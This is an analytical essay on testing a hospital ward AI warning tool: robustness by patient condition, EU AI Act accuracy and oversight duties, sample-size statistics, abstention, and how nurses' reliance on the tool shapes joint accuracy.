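Losses outside the model add up on the ward. Suppose the model catches 90% of deteriorations when the blood results are current, but only 60% on the one day in ten when the laboratory feed runs late. Overall, it catches 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%. If the screen displays only 98% of the alarms, nurses receive a timely warning for about 85% of deteriorations. Each part looks acceptable, but together they lower the rate by five points from 90%. This calculation assumes that display faults are independent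 of late feeds, but a single network fault could cause both.

The conclusion is sound, but the paper's survey adds less support than its size suggests. Owotogbe and colleagues invited 1,720 people they found on GitHub and LinkedIn, and 143 (8.3%) replied. Of the 128 whose answers they kept, 57% were between 18 and 24 years old, 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, and only a third had taken part in a robustness audit or assessment. These respondents agreed with the proposed audit requirements in 81% of their ratings. But it is easy to agree that an audit should check data quality, and such agreement doesn't show that audits built on the requirements find more failures. The researchers also acknowledge that their literature search could miss purely technical studies, because it required words such as "practitioner" and "interview".

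The written comments were more useful than the ratings. Two practitioners pointed out that the draft list left out components controlled by other companies, and the researchers added a requirement to cover them. This requirement applies to a hospital whose supplier runs the model on the supplier's own servers. The hospital can send cases and read the answers, which auditors call black-box access, but it can't inspect the model or prevent an update. Its report should name the version it tested and say which parts it couldn't examine.

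### What Article 15 requires, and from when

European law will soon require suppliers to make claims of this kind. Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Suppliers must declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Backup and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. Systems that keep learning in use need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later inputs.

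The article contains no numbers. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods of measurement, but it doesn't specify whether a declared accuracy has to be broken down by condition. A supplier could truthfully declare 90% accuracy for the ward tool, so a buyer should ask for the figures for each condition instead of relying on the declaration.

The duties do not apply yet, because an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will cover the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and law enforcement, from 2 December 2027. From 2 August 2028, they will also cover AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters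 into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's summary, gives medical devices as an example of such products, so the later date would apply to a ward tool that counts as a medical device. It adds that the delay does not materially reduce the work. Once the duties apply, a breach can cost a supplier up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The amending law also narrows the definition of "safety component", one of the main grounds for classing a system as high-risk. Software that only assists users no longer counts automatically if its failure endangers nobody. A supplier's case for describing the ward tool this way seems weak, because the tool is meant to prevent harm to patients and a missed bleed can kill.

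The postponement was partly because the technical standards were late. European standards bodies agreed in May 2023 to write them by 30 April 2025, but by late 2025 they expected to finish in early 2026. Suppliers do not have to follow the standards, but those who do are legally presumed to comply, so the content of the standards matters a great deal.

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards cannot do this for robustness. The standard the EU had adopted when they wrote describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which nobody can test. They ask for two specifications, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", and say the answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model. They compare two studies in which researchers used similar neural networks to detect disease in medical images. One group tested whether a model for detecting kidney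 cancer in tissue slides could resist deliberately manipulated images. The other tested whether a model for detecting tuberculosis in chest X-rays worked on American patients after being trained on Chinese ones. Neither group's test would have revealed anything about how its model would handle the other risk.

The two examples show that tests must vary with the use, but it is harder to decide who should choose them. If each supplier chooses its own, one maker of ward tools will test the effect of missing readings and another the effect of beta-blockers. Both will comply, and a hospital will be unable to compare their tools. Tamponi and colleagues would solve this with a second layer of standards for each domain, including a list of the disturbances that matter there, and a repository of good practice to which suppliers could propose new methods. The second layer seems right. The repository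 would need an independent body to approve proposals, because suppliers have an incentive to propose tests that their own products pass. Practitioners in the other survey also wanted common metrics and reporting, but not identical tools everywhere. A general standard could fix the five parts of a claim, a medical one could list beta-blockers among the conditions, and each hospital could still set a stricter floor.

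### Three ways to add up the results

The plain average changes with the mix of cases in the test. Frequency-weighted performance corrects for this by weighting each condition's result by that condition's share of real use. Worst-condition performance is the lowest result in any condition.

In an invented example, tool A is right on 95% of common cases and 50% of cases of a rare type that makes up 5% of patients. Tool B is right on 93% of both types.

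| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, if half the test cases are of the rare type | 72.5% | 93% |
| Frequency-weighted performance | 92.75% | 93% |
| Worst-condition performance | 50% | 93% |
| Errors among 9,500 common patients | 475 | 665 |
| Errors among 500 rare patients | 250 | 35 |

The tools have nearly equal frequency-weighted scores. Tool A scores higher only at hospitals where the rare type makes up less than about 4.4% of patients. At 4%, it scores 93.2%.

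One argument for tool A in such a hospital is that it makes fewer errors overall. A rule based only on the worst condition would ignore the 190 additional common patients whom tool B gets wrong. Even at a share of 5%, tool A would do less total harm if an error on a common patient were, on average, at least 13% more harmful than an error on a rare one. But the choice of tool also affects who bears the errors. Tool A gives a wrong answer to one rare patient in two, and those patients gain nothing from its accuracy on common patients. Setting a minimum standard for every condition, then using frequency-weighted performance to choose among the tools that pass, addresses both concerns.

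A weakness of worst-condition performance is that it depends on how finely the tester divides the cases. If the tester divides "patients on beta-blockers" by cause of deterioration, they may find that the tool catches 60% of infections and 10% of bleeds. The reported worst-condition performance then falls from 35% to 10%, although the tool has not changed. As with coverage, two suppliers' figures are comparable only if both used the same list of conditions.

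### How many cases a condition needs

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets n independent cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it gets all n right, the upper 95% bound on its failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model has no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1% after 300 cases and about 26% after ten. Even a model that fails one time in four would get ten cases right in a row about 6% of the time. For large samples with no failures, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same bound.

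The formula can also be used to find how many cases a test needs. Showing with 95% confidence that the tool catches at least 80% of deteriorations takes 14 cases without a miss. A mark of 95% takes 59 cases without a miss, and 99% takes 299. For the 80% mark, the tester needs 22 cases if one miss is allowed and 30 if two are. The tester has to fix the number of cases beforehand, because adding cases until the result looks good invalidates the calculation.

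A tool that truly catches 90% of deteriorations will catch 14 out of 14 only 23% of the time, so a 14-case test usually fails a good tool. To have an 80% chance of showing that this tool exceeds the 80% mark, the tester needs roughly 85 cases. The hospital sees 60 deteriorations a year in patients on beta-blockers, so collecting 85 takes about 17 months. For a condition that accounts for one deterioration in 200, it takes 17 years. Hospitals can collect cases faster by pooling them, as long as they record the condition in the same way.

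Because of these limits, a test of a single condition can have three results. Suppose the tester adds samples of two further groups to the beta-blocker test and judges each against a floor of 80%:

| Condition | Timely warnings | Supported with 95% confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No beta-blocker | 131 of 140 | At least 89% | Passes |
| Beta-blocker | 21 of 60 | At most 46% | Fails |
| Aged 85 and over | 43 of 50 | At least 75% | Undecided |
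| Pacemaker | 10 of 10 | At least 74% | Undecided |

The perfect score for pacemakers isn't enough for a pass, but 60 cases are enough to establish the beta-blocker failure beyond reasonable doubt, because it takes far fewer cases to show that performance is bad than to show that it is good.

Treating an "undecided" result as a failure keeps the burden of proof on the supplier, but rare conditions will then almost never pass, and patients with pacemakers will lose a tool that may well help them. If nurses watch these patients as closely as before, using the tool despite an undecided result does little harm. If the hospital plans to cut observation rounds because it has the tool, it should keep those rounds for every group that has not passed.

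All these numbers hold only if the cases are independent, and hospital records often aren't. For example, 300 successful warnings might come from 60 patients with five episodes each. If results for the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 records contain about as much information as 300 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 100 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to 3%. The cases must also be a fair sample of the condition.

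### False alarms from checking many conditions

Testing many conditions separately also raises the chance of flagging a condition that isn't weak. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time in each of 20 conditions, and a tester runs 20 cases in each and flags any condition with 15 or fewer right answers. Each condition has only a 4.3% chance of being flagged through bad luck, but the chance of at least one false flag across all 20 is 59%. The tester will therefore usually report a "worst condition" of 75% or lower for a tool that has no weak condition.

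The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence before flagging a condition. If the tester flags only conditions with 13 or fewer right answers, the chance of any false flag falls below 5%. However, this stricter rule also misses more real weaknesses. If the tool's true accuracy in a condition is 70%, the first rule would flag that condition in 76% of tests, but the stricter rule would flag it in only 39%.

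It is usually better to keep the looser rule and retest whatever it flags with fresh cases. Suppose the tester draws 60 new cases for each flagged condition and confirms the problem if the tool gets 49 or fewer right. The chance of wrongly flagging any condition in both rounds is about 3%, and the truly weak condition is still caught about 75% of the time. The retest needs new cases because the condition was flagged for its results on the old ones. Field records may not contain 60 more, so it helps to set some aside from the start.

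If the hospital instead requires positive proof in every condition before it buys, a bad tool gains no advantage from the number of tests, since it has to pass them all. But a good tool with an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has only about a 1% chance (0.8²⁰) of passing them all. A hospital that sets this requirement with small samples will reject nearly every tool, and may then quietly drop the requirement. It would do better to require proof only in the conditions where a miss would do the most harm, and to screen the rest for signs of failure.

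Some statisticians would pool similar conditions, so that the estimate for each one also uses data from the others. This makes the estimates more stable for conditions with few test cases, but it also pulls the estimate for an unusual condition towards the average. Since the tester is looking for unusual conditions, the report should still include the raw counts.

### Measuring a drop when the data change

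So far, the test cases have come from the hospital that will use the tool. Suppliers often have results only from somewhere else. The tester then needs to know how far performance falls when the patients, equipment or staff habits differ. In the basic design, the tester runs the same model on unseen cases from the original source and on cases from a new one, and compares the results.

In the tuberculosis study that Tamponi and colleagues describe, researchers trained the model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on other X-rays from the same hospital and on an American collection. However, the Shenzhen images showed confirmed tuberculosis, while the American labels recorded features associated with the disease, in a collection that also contained other lung abnormalities. A difference in score between the two sets therefore reflects both a change in patients and a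 change in what counts as a right answer. Before blaming the model for a drop, a tester should have the same doctors label a sample from both places by the same rules.

The measure in that study was the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUROC depends only on the ranking of patients, so it can miss a serious failure, and a hospital has to test the tool at the alarm threshold it will use. Suppose a different laboratory machine lowers every patient's risk score by ten points. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a patient who would have scored 75 now scores 65 and no longer triggers an alarm set at 70.

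A drop in performance also needs breaking down by condition. Say the ward tool catches 90% of deteriorations at one hospital and 75% at a second. Of the patients who deteriorate, 6% take beta-blockers at the first hospital and 20% at the second. At the first hospital, the tool catches 35% of the patients on beta-blockers and 93.5% of the others. Applying those rates to the second hospital's mix gives 0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 93.5%, or about 82%. So the mix of patients accounts for about eight of the 15 lost points, and anyone with the first hospital's results by condition could have predicted that part of the drop. The other seven points are lost because the tool catches only 85% of the patients without beta-blockers at the second hospital. The first hospital's results don't predict this loss, so somebody has to find out why it happens.

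Changes over time are harder to see. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a National Academies chapter on testing for the US Air Force, notes that distribution shift often happens gradually, for example as dirt builds up on a sensor, and that even a software update to a sensor can change the data. On the ward, about 250 patients deteriorate each quarter. If the tool's hit rate falls from 90% to 86% over a year, the difference between the first quarter and the last is small enough to be chance. A tester who has several years of records should run the tool on them in date order, because a steady decline over eight or ten quarters is visible even when the change from one quarter to the next is too small to see.

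### Cases on which the model should decline to answer

A model would be much safer if it could recognise a case outside its domain and say so. The 2023 committee judged that AI models could not do this robustly. That judgment is a reason to test a particular tool's warning flag, but it can't replace the test because it is three years old and covers models in general.

The tester needs one set of cases from inside the domain and another from outside it, excluding any that the supplier used to tune the flag. The outside cases should range from the absurd to the nearly normal. A pulse of 400 tests only whether the flag catches typing errors. More useful cases include a child on an adult ward, a patient with an artificial heart pump, and blood results from a machine that reports in different units. The tester then counts how many outside cases the tool flags and how many inside cases it flags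 wrongly.

Both rates matter because outside cases are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients fall outside the domain, and the tool flags 80% of them and 5% of the rest. It flags 160 patients correctly and 490 wrongly, so only about a quarter of the flags are justified. The other 40 patients outside the domain get an ordinary answer with no flag.

A flag for unusual inputs will also miss failures on inputs that look ordinary. A bleeding patient on beta-blockers with a pulse of 80 has no unusual value in her record. Many tools also withhold an answer when the model's confidence is low, but the model may give a high probability that this patient is well. The most informative check is therefore to run the flag on the cases the tool is known to have missed. If it flags only 3 of the 39 missed patients on beta-blockers, it gives such patients almost no protection, however well it does on patients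 with artificial hearts. Owotogbe and colleagues likewise require any such safeguard to be tested by comparing the system with and without it, and they don't count the problem as solved if the same failures remain.

When an AI tool abstains, or declines to answer, it places a burden on the people who must then decide alone, and they can make errors too. If tool A from the earlier comparison could recognise all 500 rare patients and abstain on them, it would make 475 errors on the other 9,500. Nurses who judge 80% of the rare patients correctly without help would add 100 errors, for a total of 575, compared with tool B's 700. If the nurses got only 55% right, the total would rise to 700 and tool A would lose its advantage.

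Suppose tool A recognizes rare patients imperfectly, abstaining on 70% of them and, wrongly, on 5% of the common ones. It answers for 150 rare patients and gets 75 wrong, and for 9,025 common patients and gets 451 wrong. The nurses judge the other 825 patients alone and, at 80% accuracy, get 165 wrong. The total is 691 errors, barely fewer than with tool B, and the nurses have far more work. This assumes that the tool is no more likely to be wrong on the patients it flags than on others of the same type. If it is more likely to be wrong on them, flagging them would prevent more errors. The tester can check this by recording what the tool would have answered for the flagged patients.

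Abstention also makes it easy to inflate a score. Tool A's accuracy on the patients it answers for is 94%, up from 92.75%, and a supplier could raise it further by making the tool abstain more often. The report should therefore give both the accuracy and the share of cases answered for each condition. Tool A answers for 92% of all patients but only 30% of the rare ones, so most of the rare patients get the same care as before the tool was introduced.

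Finally, the tester should check what the screen shows when the tool abstains. The ward tool is silent most of the time, and nurses will read that silence as "no sign of trouble". If it is also silent when it cannot judge a patient, nurses cannot tell the two cases apart, and every abstention on a deteriorating patient works like a miss. The hospital should count such abstentions as misses unless the screen clearly shows that only the nurse is monitoring the patient.

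## Why the model's score does not predict the joint result

A test broken down by condition gives a hospital the tool's accuracy for each kind of patient. The hospital also needs to know how often its nurses will decide correctly when they can see the tool's answer. That depends on the tool's accuracy, on how often the nurses decide correctly when the tool is right, and on how often they decide correctly when it is wrong.

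### The formula and its break-even point

If p is the AI's accuracy, then:

joint accuracy = p × (final decision right when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (final decision right when the AI is wrong)

The AI is either right or wrong on each case, so the formula adds up the two groups. We call the two rates in brackets reliance rates because they depend on what people do with right and wrong answers.

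Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nurses working alone judge 80% of patients correctly. With the tool, their final decision is right 97% of the time when the tool is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. Where the tool is 90% accurate, the joint accuracy is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 30% = 90.3%, about ten points better than the nurses alone. Where the tool is only 60% accurate, the joint accuracy falls to 0.6 × 97% + 0.4 × 30% = 70.2%. The nurses would have got 80% right without the tool, so here the tool causes about ten extra wrong decisions per hundred patients.

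The break-even point is the tool accuracy at which the joint result equals the nurses' unaided performance. Here it is (80 − 30) / (97 − 30), or about 75%. It depends heavily on how well the nurses do alone. If they got 60% right, the tool would need 45% accuracy to break even, and if they got 90% right, it would need about 90%. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) cites a standard threshold of 70% reliability, below which poor automation starts to affect people's performance. A fixed threshold may be useful for designing an experiment, but a hospital shouldn't use it to decide whether a tool helps.

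On its own, a tool with 90% accuracy makes 100 errors among 1,000 patients. The nurses correct 30 of these errors but change 27 of the 900 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of three. If the tool were 95% accurate, they would correct 15 errors and introduce 28 or 29, so the joint result would be worse than the tool's own. With these reliance rates, nurses and tool together do better than either alone only if the tool's accuracy is between about 75% and 91%.

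A less accurate tool can also give a better joint result. Suppose a second tool is only 85% accurate, but its screen shows which readings it used and how old they are, so the nurses make the right decision on 60% of the patients it gets wrong. The joint accuracy is 0.85 × 97% + 0.15 × 60% = 91.5%, compared with 90.3% for the more accurate tool.

Using the formula to predict the result in an untested condition mainly assumes that both reliance rates stay the same there. The comparison with "no tool" also assumes that nurses alone would judge 80% of patients correctly in every condition, although patients the tool misjudges may be harder for nurses too. If nurses alone would judge only 60% of the difficult patients correctly, a joint result of 70.2% would be an improvement. The formula also counts all errors equally, so a missed bleed counts the same as an unnecessary check on a healthy patient.

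### Real cases of equal accuracy and unequal results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People's accuracy rose from 55% alone to 69% with the AI on the reviews, and from 81% to 90% on the birds.

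Knowing how often people follow the AI's advice isn't enough to predict the joint result either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They get everything right if they reject only its wrong answers, but only a third right if they reject only its right answers. A hospital log in which nurses accept most of the tool's advice is consistent with either pattern.

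Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven studies in which clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. In five of the seven, the AI was simulated. Both reliance rates can be calculated from the published counts, and this table does so for five of the studies:

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision right when AI right | Final decision right when AI wrong | Joint accuracy |
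|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 80% | 66% | 77% |
| Small-bowel endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 90% | 39% | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 90% | 63% | 84% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 89% | 86% | 88% |
| Heart traces (ECGs) | 59% | 70% | 83% | 29% | 66% |

The AI's accuracy varies by only 3 points across the first four rows, but the joint accuracy varies by 11. The clinicians' own skill accounts for some of this, but the largest differences are in what happened when the AI was wrong. The X-ray result is the most impressive but probably the least reliable, because that study used only 12 images.

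When the AI is more accurate than the people, and the people never change an answer on which both agree, Campagner and colleagues also prove that the joint result is more accurate than either alone if and only if people who keep their own answer against the AI's are right more often than wrong. In the ECG study, people who did this were right 71 times and wrong 102 times, and the joint accuracy was below the AI's own. A hospital can make the same count if nurses record a first impression before seeing the tool's answer.

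In four of the seven studies, the joint result did not beat the AI. In all four, clinicians erred more often by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice. In the ECG study, they kept a wrong diagnosis against correct advice 102 times and gave up a correct diagnosis for wrong advice 12 times. For the knee scans, the figures were 238 and 21. These counts, reported by Campagner and colleagues, suggest a different explanation from their "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer may have made the clinicians reluctant to change it.

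### Why the reliance rates change

Over-reliance means accepting an AI tool's answers without enough checking to catch its errors. It can be a sensible response to a good record. If the tool has been right about 97 of the last 100 patients, a busy nurse has a good reason not to check its next answer. Nurses therefore tend to catch a smaller share of the tool's errors as it improves.

Suppose an update raises the ward tool's overall accuracy from 90% to 95% but leaves it at 60% for patients on beta-blockers. The nurses notice the improvement and check less. Their final decisions are now right 98% of the time when the tool is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. Joint accuracy rises from 90.3% to 93.6% overall but falls from 70.2% to 62.8% for patients on beta-blockers. The update has harmed the group for which the model was already weak, even though the model is no worse for any group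 of patients.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports how people used AI help on 122 low-confidence questions, where human judgement matters most. One form of help raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on the 46 questions that the AI got right and by 5.3 points on the 76 that it got wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. But participants who saw the AI's answers adopted the wrong ones more often than not, so they were a poor safeguard against its errors.

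An aid can also change where people look. In an air traffic control simulation described in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), participants had advanced automation and a simpler aid that highlighted aircraft that might conflict. They were worse at noticing a failure of the advanced automation when the highlighting failed too, which suggests that they had been looking mainly at the highlighted aircraft. Similarly, a ward screen that sorts patients by risk could lead a nurse to look least often at a patient it had wrongly ranked lowest.

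This loss of attention does not always occur. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies of partly automated cars found drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, but that the findings were inconsistent. A tester should therefore measure attention on the ward instead of assuming that it has fallen.

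Loss of practice affects performance more slowly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists de-skilling among the unintended effects of AI-based automation, along with over-reliance and reduced awareness of the situation. A nurse who has had nearly every deterioration flagged for two years has had fewer chances to spot one unprompted. De-skilling also lowers the baseline, which is how well staff perform without the tool. If that falls from 80% to 70%, a joint result of 75% changes from five points below the baseline to five points above it, although patients are no better off. The hospital should therefore measure unaided performance before it introduces the tool, and keep the result for later comparisons.

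Time pressure probably makes all this worse, but the evidence is thin. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) say that short decision times raise the risk of failure, but they offer a method of analysis and no measurements. They imagine an AI that recommends a landing sequence that the air traffic controller has no time to understand. After a few such recommendations, the controller may start to ignore them all or accept them without understanding them. Ignoring them lowers the first reliance rate and accepting them blindly lowers the second, so the same fault can have opposite effects on two people. In 2022, the National Academies still listed as a research question how time pressure affects decisions made with different kinds of AI.

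Finally, people and AI may get the same cases wrong. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that their judgements can be correlated when both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. On the ward, a bleeding patient on beta-blockers may have a normal pulse, which may mislead both the nurse and the tool.

Two studies analysed by Campagner and colleagues differed in how much the clinicians' errors overlapped with the AI's. In the ECG study, the clinicians' first diagnosis was right for 71% of the readings that the AI got right, but for only 33% of those it got wrong. In the X-ray study, the figures were 79% and 78%, so the doctors did about as well on the cases the AI got wrong. The ECG readers' final accuracy when the AI was wrong was only 29%, mainly because most of their diagnoses were already wrong before they saw its answer. They kept 71 of their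 83 correct first diagnoses in this group, so the low figure is not a sign of severe over-reliance. Better training in when to distrust the AI would have done little for these readers. They needed to get better at reading ECGs, or to have a second opinion from someone who made different mistakes.

### What two meta-analyses found

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision.

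They expressed the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). If individual scores had a standard deviation of ten points, these differences would be a gain of 6.4 points and a loss of 2.3.

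The overall loss averages two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which fits the bird and hotel experiment. Results also varied by type of task, with a loss on tasks where people choose among set options, as the ward nurses do (g = −0.27), and a gain that could be due to chance on tasks where they create something (g = 0.19).

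The comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because it sets the combination's score against the higher of two measured scores. If people and AI are both truly 80% accurate, and each measurement has a standard error of two points, the higher score will average about 81%. This could explain part of a small loss where people and AI are nearly equal, but hardly the large loss where the AI was clearly better. The gain over people alone may also be overstated, since the researchers found signs that journals favour studies that report such gains.

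The overall loss may also not apply to newer systems or to experienced users. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their decisions were right. It found tentative evidence that joint results were better in experiments with this feedback. Nurses often find out what happened to their patients, so these experiments may underestimate them. But nurses get little feedback about rare failures. If the tool's 39 missed patients on beta-blockers are spread across 200 nurses, only about one nurse in five will see such a case in a year.

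In October 2026, the same team published a preprint on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). It combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As in 2024, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second result rests on only 171 comparisons, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and humans checked 30 papers at each stage. For these reasons, the agreement with the 2024 result is more persuasive than the precise figure. Explanations made no significant difference in 2024, but in 2026 they were associated with larger gains over people alone, although this does not show that the explanations caused the gains.

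Neither analysis separates cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so neither provides the reliance rates a hospital needs. A 2014 meta-analysis comes closer by examining what happens when automation fails. It combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more within a stage of the work or takes over later stages, for example by recommending an action after analysing the information.

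The rank correlations here run from −1 to +1 and measure how consistently performance rises or falls with more automation, but not by how much. Performance in routine work rose with the degree of automation (+0.51, from 16 experiments). When the automation broke down and people had to take over, performance fell as the degree of automation rose (−0.34, from nine experiments). In the six experiments where the more automated version went beyond analysing information to choosing actions, the correlations were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for breakdowns. For the ward, this suggests that a tool that displays a trend is safer when it fails than one that recommends an action. However, most of the experiments used students, and the breakdowns forced people to take over, whereas a nurse gets no signal to take over when the tool misses a patient.

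Researchers still dispute whether the pattern holds for experts doing complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it, as they reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, a group that included three of the 2014 analysis's four authors, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulation and its measures were not a proper test. They call the pattern the lumberjack effect because a taller tree falls further. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so experiments on simple systems cannot be used to predict results in complex ones. Hospital wards are complex and nurses are experts, so this dispute means a hospital cannot rely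 on either side's conclusion.

### The case for testing only the model

One argument for testing only the model is that an AI may be so much better than people that their involvement lowers accuracy. If the ward tool were right 99% of the time, the reliance rates in the example would give a joint accuracy of 96.3%, or nearly four errors per hundred patients instead of one. The 2024 meta-analysis found that, on average, such losses occurred when the AI was better than people, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then. In such cases, requiring a human check can mean accepting more errors for the sake of reassurance.

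The argument is correct wherever the AI really is that good, but an average of 95% or 99% doesn't establish this for every condition. Suppose the tool is right for 99% of the patients in a common group, which makes up nine-tenths of the total, and for 60% of the rest. With the same reliance rates, and with nurses who get 80% right alone, the hospital has at least four options:

| Who decides | Overall accuracy |
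|---|---|
| Tool alone for everyone | 95.1% |
| Nurses with the tool for everyone | 93.7% |
| Tool alone for the common group, nurses with the tool for the rest | 96.1% |
| Tool alone for the common group, nurses without the tool for the rest | 97.1% |

A human check on every patient gives the worst result of the four, as the argument predicts. The best result comes from switching the tool off for the group it does badly on. To find this out, the hospital needs the tool's results by condition, the nurses' unaided results and their results together. It also needs a way to identify that group beforehand, such as the drug chart. The evidence for dividing work like this is still slight. In 2024, only three of the experiments had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. The 2026 analysis found better joint results where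 people and AI divided the work, but it can't show that the division was the cause.

Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people can be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even when they lower average accuracy. This justifies keeping a nurse only if measurements show that she prevents such errors.

A second objection is that joint results depend on the particular users and screen, so a result from one hospital may not hold at another. This is true, and a redesigned screen or a new intake of nurses can also make last year's result obsolete. In the 2026 analysis, paid online participants benefited less from AI than other people did, and results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. But the differences between hospitals remain even if only the model is tested. If a supplier reports the two reliance rates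 for each condition, along with who the users were and what they saw, another hospital can run a smaller test in the conditions that matter most to it and see whether its own nurses behave the same way.

The third objection is that testing people and AI together takes more time and money than testing the model alone. A computer can run 10,000 old records through a model overnight and repeat the test exactly after every update. If 30 nurses judge 20 cases each at five minutes a case, the test takes 50 hours of their time and yields 600 decisions. If the cases are a fair sample and the tool is 90% accurate, only about 60 of those decisions involve a wrong answer. A rate of 30% observed in those 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 points, even if the decisions were independent. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), written by the developers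 of a method called Joint Activity Testing, concedes that the method is expensive and slow and requires expertise.

The cost is a good reason to keep the joint test small, and to skip it when its result could not change the decision. If the tool acts without human involvement, as when software sorts laboratory samples, a test of the whole technical system is enough. A joint test is also unnecessary if the tool has failed so badly that nobody would buy it. If its accuracy for deteriorating patients on beta-blockers is 35%, nurses would have to catch about 71% of its misses just to match an unaided rate of 80%. After an update, the earlier joint result can still be used for a while if nothing the nurses see has changed and the tool gives the same answers on a broad set of cases.

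A low-stakes tool may not justify the expense of joint testing either. For a tool that nurses will consult about patients who could die, a poor score for the model alone is enough to reject it, but approval also requires testing how nurses perform with it.

### What a legal duty of oversight leaves unproven

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The EU has postponed it, along with other rules such as Article 15 on accuracy and robustness. A hospital could mistake compliance for evidence that its nurses will catch the tool's errors.

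But a duty to oversee the tool doesn't determine how many errors the overseer catches. Suppose two hospitals each assign trained nurses to check the same tool, in a condition where it is 60% accurate. At the first, nurses make the right decision on 30% of the cases the tool gets wrong, and joint accuracy is 70.2%. At the second, they do so on 70% of these cases, and joint accuracy is 86.2%. Both hospitals have human oversight, but patients at the first are worse off than if the nurses had worked without the tool.

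The research gives no reason to assume that a hospital will resemble the second one. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the results on human oversight as mixed. Operators have caught errors by automated systems in some important cases, but measures meant to help them, such as training and confidence scores, have had inconsistent effects. The paper also repeats the more basic criticism that organisations often introduce AI because they expect it to make better decisions than their experts, and then rely on the same experts to notice when it is wrong.

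In their commentary for AI Frontiers, the developers of Joint Activity Testing criticise Article 14 and the main American guidance on AI risk for calling for oversight without examining how AI changes people's decisions. They have an interest in making this criticism because they are promoting a method for examining those changes. But regardless of their evidence, assigning an overseer is different from measuring what the overseer achieves. The law can reasonably require oversight before anyone knows how well it works, because a person with the authority to intervene at least has the chance to do so.

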